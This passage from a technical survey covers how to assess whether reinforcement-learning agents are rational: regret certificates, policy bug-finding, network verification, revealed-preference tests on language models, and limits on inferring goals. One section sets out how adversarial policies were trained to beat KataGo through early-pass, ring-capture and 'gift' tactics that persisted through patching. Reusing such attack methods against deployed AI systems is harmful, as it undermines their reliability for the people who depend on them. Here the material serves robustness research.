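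For small tasks, the algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state and builds a model of the environment from its experience. It then works backward from the last step twice, once adding a margin for uncertainty at each step to get an upper limit on the optimal value, and once subtracting the margin to get a lower limit on the current policy's value. The certificate is the difference between these limits at the starting state. If the upper limit is 8.1 and the lower limit is 7.4, the coming episode's expected loss is at most 0.7.

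The margins shrink only as counts grow, and they start out very large. With 48 states and four actions, as in Cliff Walking, ten steps per episode and $\delta = 0.05$, one term of the published margin is $216{,}000\,\phi^2$, where $\phi^2$ is roughly 10 divided by the number of visits. The algorithm has to try an action in a state about 215,000 times before this term alone drops below 10, the largest possible return. Even if it spread its visits perfectly evenly, that would take over four million episodes. (Dann and colleagues also give a version with tighter margins in practice.)

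A neural network that acts on camera images may never see the same image twice, so its count for each image would stay at zero or one, and every certificate would be at its maximum, 10 out of 10. Certificates for deep policies therefore need some known structure that lets experience in one state reduce the uncertainty about another. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends deploying a policy only once its certificate falls below a set tolerance. It also lists an open problem, which is to find guarantees for very large networks under conditions that can be verified from data. Current results rely on Bellman completeness, which requires the learner's class of functions to contain the right side of the Bellman equation for every value function in the class. According to the survey, practitioners can rarely check this condition.

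Dann and colleagues study a structured case in which each episode comes with a visible context, such as a patient's medical history, and the rewards and dynamics depend linearly on that context. They simulated a task with 10 states, 40 actions, five steps and ten context variables for four million episodes, and changed the mix of contexts halfway through. The policy's true loss jumped after the change, and so did the certificates. Over the whole run their correlation was 0.94, although the algorithm never observed the true loss.

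This result is encouraging for deployment, where unfamiliar cases are the main worry. But the algorithm could identify the new cases as unfamiliar because it could observe the contexts and the rules linking contexts to outcomes stayed the same. If a robot's brakes wear out and no context variable reflects the wear, the algorithm will keep pooling old and new experience, and its certificates may stay low while the true loss rises.

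## Searching for bad decisions and proving their absence

A policy can have low average regret and still make terrible decisions in a few states. If it acts perfectly except from one starting state in 10,000, where it earns none of the 10 available points, its average regret is only 0.001. Testers search for such states directly, while verifiers try to prove that none exist.

### What counts as a bug

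Engineers often test automated systems by looking for failures such as crashes. But some failures are unavoidable. A car that starts a metre behind a stationary lorry at motorway speed will hit it under any policy. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, in *Debugging a Policy* (2022), therefore call a state $s$ a bug in policy $\pi$ only if some other policy would do better from there, so that

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) > 0.$$

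This difference is the policy's regret when an episode starts at $s$. The assessor can choose a strict test, in which the values measure the total cost of reaching a goal, or a lenient one, in which they measure only whether the policy reaches a goal when it could.

Under this definition a state can be a bug even though the policy's first action there is optimal, because the mistake may come later. Steinmetz and colleagues considered flagging only states with a wrong action, but loops defeat that approach. Picture a robot in one of two adjoining rooms, each with its own exit. Crossing to the other room first never rules out leaving, so no single crossing is a mistake, but a robot that always crosses will never leave. (With a fixed horizon, as in Qian and colleagues' theory, this can't happen. Crossing at the last step puts the exit out of reach, so the rational value loss appears there.)

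### Confirming a bug without the optimum

Deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as optimal planning, according to *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, but confirming some bugs is much easier. If a policy gets a return of 4 from a state and an assessor finds a plan that gets 7, the policy's regret in that state is at least 3, whatever the optimum is.

Steinmetz and colleagues prove that an assessor who has only upper and lower bounds on the optimal value can confirm a bug only when the lower bound exceeds the policy's value. An upper bound doesn't help by itself. If no policy can get more than 9 and this one gets 4, the optimum might still be 4. They also prove that comparing the bounds at two states can't reveal more.

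Researchers have used several methods to look for better plans than the policy's. Lookahead tries every sequence of two actions, returns control to the policy after each, and checks whether any of the results beats the original run. Another method passes the policy's plan to an existing program that searches for better versions. If the agent can undo every action, the lenient test needs no search, because a route to the goal always exists and every failure is a bug.

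The researchers tested ASNets, neural networks that learn to solve whole families of planning problems. They used only problems that the policy solved from the normal start, and they generated other states with short random walks. In half of the comparison below, the walks favoured actions after which the policy took a long time to reach the goal.

| Task | Standard problems solved | Missed a reachable goal, unbiased walks | Missed a reachable goal, biased walks | Reached the goal, but a cheaper plan turned up |
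|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 24 of 30 | 8.5% | 64.4% | 56.5% |
| Scanalyzer (moving plants on conveyor belts) | 50 of 50 | 4.0% | 28.5% | 16.3% |
| Gripper (carrying balls between rooms) | 35 of 35 | 0% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 40 of 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two percentages are shares of all test states, and the last is a share of the states from which the policy reached the goal, again with biased walks.

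The Scanalyzer policy solved every standard problem, but short random walks still found states from which it failed. The Gripper policy never failed, but it nearly always took a suboptimal route. These percentages don't estimate how often a deployed policy would go wrong, because biasing the walks raised the Scanalyzer figure sevenfold without changing the policy.

### A crash on an emptier road

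In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022), Eniser, Gros and colleagues confirm bugs by comparing two related states. Their clearest example is a simulated two-lane highway with fast cars on the left and slow ones on the right. The agent can change lane or speed, and it gets 100 points for reaching the end of the road and loses 100 for a crash.

Take a state $s$ with three cars ahead, and let $t$ be the same state with one of them removed. Any way of driving that avoids a crash from $s$ also avoids one from $t$, because the driver can behave as though the missing car were still there. The lowest achievable crash probability, $P^*$, is therefore no higher from $t$ than from $s$. Now suppose the policy crashes 2% of the time from $s$ and 10% of the time from $t$. Then

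$$P^*(t) \leq P^*(s) \leq P^{\pi}(s) = 0.02 < 0.10 = P^{\pi}(t).$$

The crash rate from $t$ was at least 8 percentage points higher than it needed to be. Each crash scores −100 instead of +100, so without discounting the regret from $t$ is at least 16 points. The assessor doesn't need the optimal policy to show this, because they already know a better plan without searching for one, which is to drive from $t$ as the policy drives from $s$.

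The highway is simple enough for an exact calculation, which found an average of 588.7 bugs per test run. Comparing related states found 553.2, or 94% as many. The policy was fairly good, with an average reward of 21 when the best achievable was about 30.

Some of those 553 may be false alarms. The program estimated each crash probability from only 50 runs, compared each state with up to 500 harder ones, and reported a bug if any of the harder ones looked safer. Suppose the chance of an unavoidable crash is 10% in every state and the extra cars make no difference. If a state shows five crashes in 50 runs, each harder state has a 43% chance of showing fewer, so a false alarm is almost certain with 500 comparisons. Eniser and colleagues leave proper confidence bounds to future work. Until then, an assessor can retest each suspicious pair of states with new runs.

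They also tried a faster version that gives both runs the same sequence of random events. This removes the sampling noise but introduces hindsight, because the better run may have succeeded only through luck that no agent could have predicted. The problem was small in Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft by firing its engines. The 50-run comparison confirmed 98% of the bugs that the fast version found in that game. At least half of the policy's failures there were unavoidable, so an assessor who only counted crashes would have blamed the policy for many that weren't its fault.

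The method is reliable only if the state assumed to be easier really is easier. *Gimitest* (2026) applies it to Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and reports over 100 bugs. It treats a smaller initial tilt as easier. But a pole that leans right while swinging quickly to the left might be harder to save if it starts with less tilt, because it passes the vertical sooner and faster. To confirm a bug in such a case, the assessor should find a run that keeps the pole up from the smaller tilt. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* derives the easier states from the planning problem's rules instead of relying on intuition.

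### Rivals for the policy

A better plan can also come from another trained policy. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026), in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, compare a policy with earlier versions saved during its own training. If an earlier version does better from some state, that state is a bug. A version that never reaches the goal may still handle one stretch of the route better, so they also combine the versions by switching between them during a run. These comparisons were competitive with the best existing tests, and combining them with those tests worked better still.

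*Learning from the Test* (2026) trains new challengers and looks for bugs, which are starting states where a challenger beats the agent under test. It compares three ways of training challengers in five environments. A method called BCQ found the most bugs in all five, with an average of about 2,518. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, it found 3,752, against 2,144 and 1,243 for the other two methods. The challengers with the highest returns were not always the best at finding bugs. This makes sense because a challenger only has to beat the agent in particular states, and one that is mediocre overall may do that more often.

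Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues extend policy testing to safety when actions have uncertain outcomes (*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*). Eniser, Lin and colleagues use policy testing during training (*Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, 2025).

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence. If an assessor draws 3,000 starting states at random from deployment and confirms no bugs, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.1% of starting states are bugs that the test can confirm. The test may miss most bugs. In VisitAll, a planning task where the agent has to visit the cells of a grid, lookahead confirmed only about 20% of the policy's avoidable failures. At that rate, up to 0.5% of starting states could be bugs. This calculation doesn't apply to a biased search, because its test states are not a random sample of deployment.

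### Superhuman players that lose to weak ones

The frequency of bad states means little if someone else can choose which states the policy faces. In the best-known example, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), researchers attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search, and it learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained an adversary to beat a frozen copy of it. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

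Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. The researchers then blocked this strategy with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search. It also won 1,007 of 1,052 games when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human. Even with ten million visits per move, the unpatched KataGo lost 72% of its games to this adversary.

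The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it, so KataGo's losses to it are clearly avoidable. If we treat the adversary as the environment and count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, KataGo's expected return at 4,096 visits is about 0.04. If a competent amateur would win nearly every game against the same adversary, KataGo's regret is about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1.

Missing information is a poor explanation for why KataGo needlessly lets an enormous group of stones die. KataGo sees the whole board, and its search applies the rules correctly. It doesn't know its opponent's strategy, but this is a mistake against almost any opponent. An assessor who had measured its average result against strong human players would have found almost no sign of the problem.

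KataGo's developer began training it on the ring positions in December 2022. They made up 0.08% of its practice games at first, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the resulting networks, along with a version they hardened themselves through nine rounds of attack and defence. The defended networks beat the adversaries they had trained against most of the time. New adversaries still beat them:

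| KataGo version | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on more positions | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

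Tseng and colleagues put the superhuman threshold at 64 visits per move, so every entry in the table involves superhuman play. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then prevents it from capturing one in return. The last adversary in the table used less than 5% of the compute used to train its victim.

The researchers also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, and the ring attack still worked. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, lists five other superhuman programs that the attack affects, including Leela Zero and FineArt. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots.

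The defences reduced the ring attack's win rate at high search from 72% to around 50%, although the two figures come from different settings, and forced attackers to find new variants. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so a later KataGo may be harder to beat. Each time the defended program stopped losing to known attacks, it would have passed a test built from those attacks, but a new search then found another way to beat it.

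### Checking every input of a network

Neural network verification aims to check a whole set of inputs at once. The verifier takes a network, a set of possible inputs and a condition on the outputs, and either proves that the condition holds for every input in the set or finds an input that violates it.

A tiny driving policy shows how this works. Let $x$ be the distance in metres to the car ahead, between 0 and 10, and let the policy speed up whenever

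$$f(x) = \max(0,\,x-4) - 2\max(0,\,x-8) - 1$$

is positive. Each maximum is a ReLU, the most common kind of unit in such networks, which outputs zero unless its input is positive. Between 0 and 4, between 4 and 8, and between 8 and 10, the function is a straight line, so its highest value on any piece is at one end. To prove that the policy never speeds up within 5 metres of the car ahead, the verifier needs only the values at 0, 4 and 5, which are −1, −1 and 0. That covers infinitely many distances, which no amount of testing could. If the limit is 6 metres instead, the verifier finds $f(6) = 1$ and returns it as a counterexample.

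Checking every piece is hard because there can be so many. A network with one layer of 128 hidden units, the number in Qian and colleagues' agent, can have up to 11 million pieces with four inputs, 1.5 trillion with eight, and nearly $10^{26}$ with 24. Practical tools avoid listing them all by using estimates that take less computation. One such method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each unit separately. In the example, the first maximum ranges from 0 to 6 and the second from 0 to 2, which gives an upper bound of 5 for $f$. The true maximum is 3, because the first maximum can't be 6 while the second is 0. An upper bound computed this way is never too low, but it can be too high to prove a true claim. Here, a verifier that relied on it would fail to prove that $f$ stays below 4.

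### How hard verification is

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, study the simple question of whether any input makes a network's output positive. This is NP-hard, so no algorithm can answer it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. It's still NP-hard for networks with a single input if they can have many layers. Approximating the largest output within any constant factor is also NP-hard.

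Computing a network's Lipschitz constant is also NP-hard. The bounds on the rational risk gap need such a constant for the optimal values, so an assessor would face an NP-hard calculation even if they substituted a network's learned values for the optimal ones.

These are worst-case results, but *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports that exact verification remains hard after random noise is added to a network's parameters. This suggests that the difficulty is not limited to contrived networks.

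Froese and colleagues also proved that listing all the pieces is essentially the fastest possible method if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Listing takes time proportional to about $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ for $\ell$ layers, $n$ units per layer and $d$ inputs. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $m$ variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cm}$ for some fixed $c > 0$.

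The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that, with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it, again with a proof in Lean. The claim that listing the pieces is essentially optimal therefore no longer has this support.

That doesn't mean faster verification is available. The consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true, as Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Froese and colleagues turn the search for a clique, a group of $k$ points in a graph that are all connected to one another, into a verification problem whose number of inputs grows in proportion to $k$. This translation is still valid. An algorithm that greatly reduced the exponent $d$ for verification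 would also greatly reduce the exponent $k$ for finding cliques. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't provide one.

The NP-hardness results don't rely on the hypothesis. Neither does a related result by Froese and colleagues, which rests on another standard assumption, one the refutation doesn't contradict. Under that assumption, the running time can't have a form like $2^d n^3$, in which the number of inputs appears only in a factor separate from the network's size.

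The new algorithm doesn't help in practice either. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that even its better version is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds that it brings no improvement for problems such as the travelling salesman, because rewriting them as 3-SAT takes too many variables. Rewriting a network's arithmetic as 3-SAT probably takes too many as well.

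### From one decision to a whole episode

A proof that a policy never speeds up within 5 metres of another car covers one decision at a time. It doesn't show that the car avoids crashing, because that also depends on the road and the other drivers. Probabilistic model checking accounts for these with a model of the environment, which the assessor supplies along with all its transition probabilities. Once the policy is fixed, each state has a known probability of leading to each other state, so the checker can calculate the probability of ever reaching a dangerous state (a safety property) or a goal (a reachability property).

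The calculation works backward like the one for optimal values, but it uses the policy's action at each step instead of the best one. If a robot walks along a cliff edge for ten steps and the model gives it a 1% chance of slipping off at each one, it falls with probability $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. The result has no sampling error and includes even dangers that arise once in a million episodes. When positions vary continuously, the checker can divide the space into boxes and use network verification to find which actions the policy might take in each one. If it can't rule out a bad action, it assumes the policy takes it, so the calculated risk may be too high but not too low.

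A policy can be safe without being rational. For example, a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies every rule about collisions. The true-environment standard requires an action with the highest $Q^*$ in every state. An engineer can define a collision before doing any calculation, but finding $Q^*$ requires solving a planning problem. To check directly that every action is optimal, the assessor therefore has to solve that problem as well as analyse the network. If the environment is small enough to compute the optimal values, a checker can compare the policy's actions with them, as in the experiments with computable optima.

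Proving that a policy is *nearly* optimal can be easier, because bounds on the values are enough. In Cliff Walking without noise, the shortest safe path takes 13 steps. If a checker proves that the policy always reaches the goal within 15 steps without falling, the policy's regret is at most 2, and the assessor doesn't need to compute $Q^*$ for the other states.

Verification could also make Bellman error more useful. A small error limits a greedy agent's regret only if it holds at every state, including those missing from the data, and a verifier with an exact model of the environment could in principle check them all. This check is demanding because it involves the network's values at a state and at every possible next state, and the dynamics that connect them.

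All of these proofs are about the model. If the real chance of slipping at the cliff edge is 2% instead of the model's 1%, the robot falls 18.3% of the time, and the proof of 9.6% is correct only for the model. The assessor can allow for this by proving the result for a range of slip probabilities, provided the real one lies within it. A bug found in a simulator also depends on the simulator, but it is easier to check than a proof, because an engineer can often recreate that one situation on the real machine and see whether it fails, but can't recreate every situation that a proof covers.

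In Go the model is exact, because the rules are the whole environment apart from the opponent. A proof that KataGo never loses to a ring attack would therefore hold in every real game. But Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states, too many for a checker to go through one by one. The proof would also have to cover both KataGo's network and its search.

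## Consistency tests that need no known optimum

The methods so far compare an agent with something better, such as an optimal policy, a rival, or a plan that avoids a crash. Economists often don't need this comparison. In economics, rationality has come to mean consistency, according to the survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*. A tester then only has to check whether a set of choices could all serve some single goal.

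### Betting against an agent's probabilities

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes three consistency tests for language models and other AI systems. Each relies on a representation theorem, which proves that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective fits it. Because the axioms are sufficient, an agent that satisfies them can't fail any further test of the same kind of rationality on the same data.

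The simplest test checks whether any probability distribution fits the probabilities an agent reports. Suppose an agent in the three-label guessing task reports a probability of 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. A bettor sells it three tickets at those prices, each of which pays 1 if its label is correct. The agent pays 1.20 for the set and gets back 1, so it loses 0.20 whichever label is correct. Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can guarantee a profit like this exactly when no probability distribution fits the reported numbers.

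Andrews uses the largest guaranteed profit as a penalty. Let $p(E_i)$ be the stated probability of event $E_i$, and let $b_i$ be the bettor's stake on it, which is negative when the bettor sells. The penalty is

$$L(p) = \max_{b}\ \min_{\omega}\ \sum_i b_i\left(\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega) - p(E_i)\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if the event happens in outcome $\omega$ and 0 otherwise, and the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1. In the example, the bettor sells a third of each ticket and makes 0.067 for certain. The same number measures how far the agent is from coherence. To make its probabilities add up to 1, someone would have to move at least one of them by 0.067 or more, and lowering all three by that amount is enough.

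The test can't detect beliefs that are coherent but wrong. For example, an agent has a penalty of zero if it assigns a probability of 0.98 to a wrong label and 0.01 to each of the other two.

### Choices under a budget

Preferences can also contradict one another. Imagine a purchasing agent that spends 10 on apples and bread on each of two days:

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What it bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
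|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | 10 | 8 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | 10 | 8 |

On Monday the agent could have bought Tuesday's basket and had 2 left over, so its choice reveals a preference for Monday's basket, but its choice on Tuesday reveals the opposite. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, forbids such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of several baskets. If the choices reveal that the agent prefers basket X to basket Y, then X must have cost at least as much as Y when the agent chose Y. Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with the amount of each good explains them all.

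Andrews measures the size of the violation with the critical cost efficiency index. A tester counts a basket as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the agent spent, and lowers $e$ until the contradictions disappear. The contradictions in this example disappear just below $e = 0.8$, so the index is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2.

In this example, the penalty is also a lower bound on waste. Under any utility function, one of the two baskets is at least as good as the other. On the day the agent bought the basket that was no better, it spent 10 when it could have bought one at least as good for 8. So a tester who doesn't know which basket is better can still show that the agent wasted at least a fifth of one day's budget.

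(The index can equal 1 despite a violation if some basket costs exactly the whole budget. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random avoids this with probability one, provided the agent always spends its full budget and treats each choice separately.)

An agent could pass both tests and still fail to combine its beliefs with its preferences. Andrews's third test covers this, using a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. The agent buys claims that pay 1 in a particular state of the world. Suppose it makes two purchases:

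| Purchase | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.30 | 10 | 9 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 3 |

These choices satisfy GARP, because the agent spent only 2 on the second purchase and couldn't have afforded the first portfolio. But no single belief about the weather explains them if each extra unit of money is worth no more to the agent than the one before. Under that assumption, buying more rain claims at twice the price makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and buying more dry claims at equal prices makes sense only if dry weather is at least as likely as rain.

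The general condition is the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility. A tester lists pairs of payoffs, with the larger one on the left, so that every state and every purchase appears equally often on both sides. The tester then divides the price of each left-hand claim by the price of its right-hand partner and multiplies the ratios. The axiom requires the product to be at most 1. In the example, the pairs are 10 rain claims over 9 dry ones and 3 dry claims over 1 rain claim. The product is $(0.60/0.30) \times (0.50/0.50) = 2$, which violates the axiom. The penalty measures how much the tester must shrink the left-hand payoffs to remove the violation. A factor of 0.9 reduces the 10 rain claims to 9, no longer more than the dry claims, so the penalty is 0.1.

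### What passing and failing show

An agent that passes these tests behaves as though it were maximising some objective. The tests don't identify that objective, and many objectives usually fit the same finite set of choices. A policy that always guesses A perfectly fits the goal of saying "A". The behaviour of the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin fits the goal of reaching the right-hand wall. An agent that reliably got the lowest return its environment allowed would also be consistent, although its regret would be as large as possible.

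*Math for AI safety* (2026) cautions against assuming that an agent trained to maximise a reward will adopt that reward as its utility function once deployed. It says that a theory that could predict the utility function from the training process would be an important advance, but has yet to be developed.

Failing a test is more informative than passing it, but how much more depends on the axioms. The weather test assumes that the agent doesn't enjoy risk, so an agent that does can fail it while maximising expected utility. The test also rules out ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Some people would want that caution in a system that faces real uncertainty. Andrews points to weaker axioms that permit it, though more patterns of behaviour satisfy them.

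### Results from language models

Language models suit these tests because a tester can give them thousands of invented choices at little cost. The results so far are mixed. The 2023 paper *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* reports that GPT-3.5 had an average efficiency index above 0.997 on budget problems about risk, time, social preferences and food. Human subjects scored lower in similar experiments, but the problems involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, so the model had few opportunities to contradict itself. Later work found that compliance with GARP drops substantially when a prompt assigns the model a role such as "biotechnology expert".

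Models have done worse on tests of whether their probabilities are consistent. Several groups that Andrews cites found systematic incoherence in models' forecasts, even when the models reasoned at length. One of these groups also found that more consistent forecasters were more accurate, so incoherence may help identify inaccurate forecasts before anyone knows the right answer. In another experiment, reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts made a model more coherent, although the training did not target coherence directly.

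The evidence on whether language models satisfy the axioms of expected utility is contested. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that larger models mostly do, but later stress tests still showed considerable incoherence. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no one who had run the joint test of beliefs and preferences on a language model. The closest result he cites is that models' stated probabilities don't fully account for their decisions.

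All these results depend on how the tester asks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that they vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. Andrews recommends keeping one role for each batch of questions but varying the wording within it, and he counts contradictions between wordings as real violations. This seems right for a deployed model, because its users will phrase the same problem in different ways. Some axioms are also hard to test directly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines six indices of consistency, including one for continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in preference. No finite set of questions can establish continuity, so the index checks only a grid of points.

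### Testing beliefs through actions

Most reinforcement learning agents can't state probabilities or make purchases, but a tester can change the evidence they receive and observe how their actions change. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) did this with networks whose weights are frozen and which adapt to a new task by reading a record of their earlier actions and rewards.

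The tasks were bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. The main model was the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT. In training, it reads records from many bandits and learns to predict the best arm in each. Earlier theory showed that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, DPT would perform posterior sampling, choosing each arm with the posterior probability that it is best, as in Thompson sampling. Chen and colleagues tested whether this holds for networks trained on finite data. They trained small four-layer networks on 80,000 bandits with five arms or 800,000 with ten.

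Their first test checks whether the agent ignores details of the record that shouldn't matter. If an arm's rewards vary randomly around a fixed average with known noise, a Bayesian needs only the number of pulls and the total reward to learn about that arm. For example, if an arm gave rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, sorting them into 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 shouldn't change the agent's next choice, and neither should replacing them with 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, which have the same total. For each setting, the researchers applied such changes to 5,000 records and tested whether the action probabilities shifted on average.

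The second test uses the martingale property. If an agent chooses an arm with probability 0.6, but its predictions imply that further evidence will raise this to 0.7 on average, the probability should already be 0.7. In the test, a model simulates 5,000 continuations of one record using its own predictions of actions and rewards, and the average later probability is compared with the current one. DPT can't do this because it doesn't predict rewards, so the test required building two variants that do.

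| Model | What it learns to predict | Rejections in the first test | Rejections in the martingale test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | The best arm | 56 of 56 | Not possible |
| DPT′ | The best arm and its reward | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | The next arm and reward in an expert's record | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

For DPT, the p-values in the first test ranged from 0.0002 to below $10^{-300}$. Yet GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling in bandits with normally distributed rewards. An agent can therefore perform well even if it updates its beliefs incorrectly.

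A tiny p-value shows that a shift is real, but the shift may still be small. For example, if an action's probability changes by an average of 0.1 percentage points across 5,000 records, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the p-value is about $10^{-12}$. Some of GDPT's martingale violations were barely detectable. In one set of 15 tests, seven had p-values between 0.01 and 0.1.

The altered records also looked unlike anything in training, since the replacement rewards had a typical spread of about 0.58, compared with 0.3 for the real ones. A Bayesian who wasn't sure how noisy the rewards were would be right to react to that, and one who thought the arms might change over time would be right to care about order. The first test therefore rules out a Bayesian with the correct model of these bandits, but not one with a broader or mistaken model. Sensitivity to order can't be the whole explanation,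 because DPT and DPT′ both still reacted to the replaced rewards after the researchers rebuilt them so that order couldn't affect them.

The martingale result for DPT′ is weaker evidence, because even a perfectly trained version could fail the test. Suppose arm 2 always pays 0.5, and arm 1 either always pays 1, with probability 0.6, or always pays 0, with probability 0.4. An ideal agent picks arm 1 with probability 0.6. But DPT′ learns to predict the reward of the best arm, so whenever it simulates choosing arm 1, it generates a reward of 1. After one simulated step, its average probability of choosing arm 1 rises from 0.6 to $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.84$. GDPT's violations are better evidence because it learns from the rewards that actually followed each choice.

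Even a clear martingale violation wouldn't show that an agent is irrational. A Bayesian who always picks the arm with the highest expected reward chooses that arm with probability 1 now, but expects to switch sometimes as it learns more. Its action probabilities therefore violate the martingale property even though its beliefs satisfy it. The martingale test is specific to agents that choose by posterior sampling, while the first test applies to any Bayesian whose choices depend only on its posterior.

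### Separating reward from rationality

All these tests look for some goal that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that every goal fits once the agent may be irrational. They describe an agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

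For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$. The policy that always guesses A has at least four explanations:

| What the agent might want | How it would have to plan | How rational it would be |
|---|---|---|
| To name the correct label | It repeats guesses that have failed | Poor |
| To say "A" | It takes the action with the highest reward | Perfect |
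| To avoid saying "A" | It takes the action with the lowest reward | As bad as possible |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed rule | Perfect, since no action is better than another |

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then the pair $(-p, -R)$ produces the same behaviour as $(p, R)$ in every environment. For example, a skilled chess player who wants to win makes the same moves as a player who wants to lose but always chooses the worst moves for losing.

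Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the last three in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces its planner and reward. Any such program also yields the policy, by applying the planner to the reward, and a program for the policy needs only a few extra lines to produce each of those three explanations. In any reasonable programming language, they are therefore almost as short as the shortest possible explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds only a few lines.

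They conjecture, but don't prove, that for humans the explanation people would accept is longer. They argue that a full account of human biases would contain a lot of detail and that people disagree about what counts as a bias. The conjecture may be false. The shortest description of a perfect chess player's moves is probably the rules, a search procedure and the goal of winning, which is also the natural explanation. The reversed version would then be slightly longer. If it took ten more bits, a standard simplicity prior would favour the natural explanation by 1,024 to 1. But with so small a difference, a different programming language could make the reversed version shorter, and no amount of observed behaviour would correct the mistake.

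Another objection is that the same argument would also rule out progress in physics, because "there are no laws of nature, only a list of everything that happens" fits all the evidence too. Physicists make progress anyway by preferring simple theories. This comparison only partly answers the argument, because competing physical theories usually predict different results in some possible experiment, whereas $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$ never do.

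Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about what rational behaviour looks like. They also conclude that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about one another's goals. The designer's reward is enough to measure a reinforcement learning agent's regret, but not to diagnose its cause. The CoinRun agent's regret is the same whether it is bad at seeking coins or good at running right, but an engineer would fix each case differently.

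Even a known goal and a perfect planner leave some of the agent's behaviour undetermined. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the results of both in training. The first succeeds 40% of the time and the second 60%, so it prefers the second. In deployment, patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything observable in training:

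| | First treatment succeeds | Second treatment succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Training, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Deployment, if the first model is right | 20% | 80% |
| Deployment, if the second model is right | 80% | 40% |

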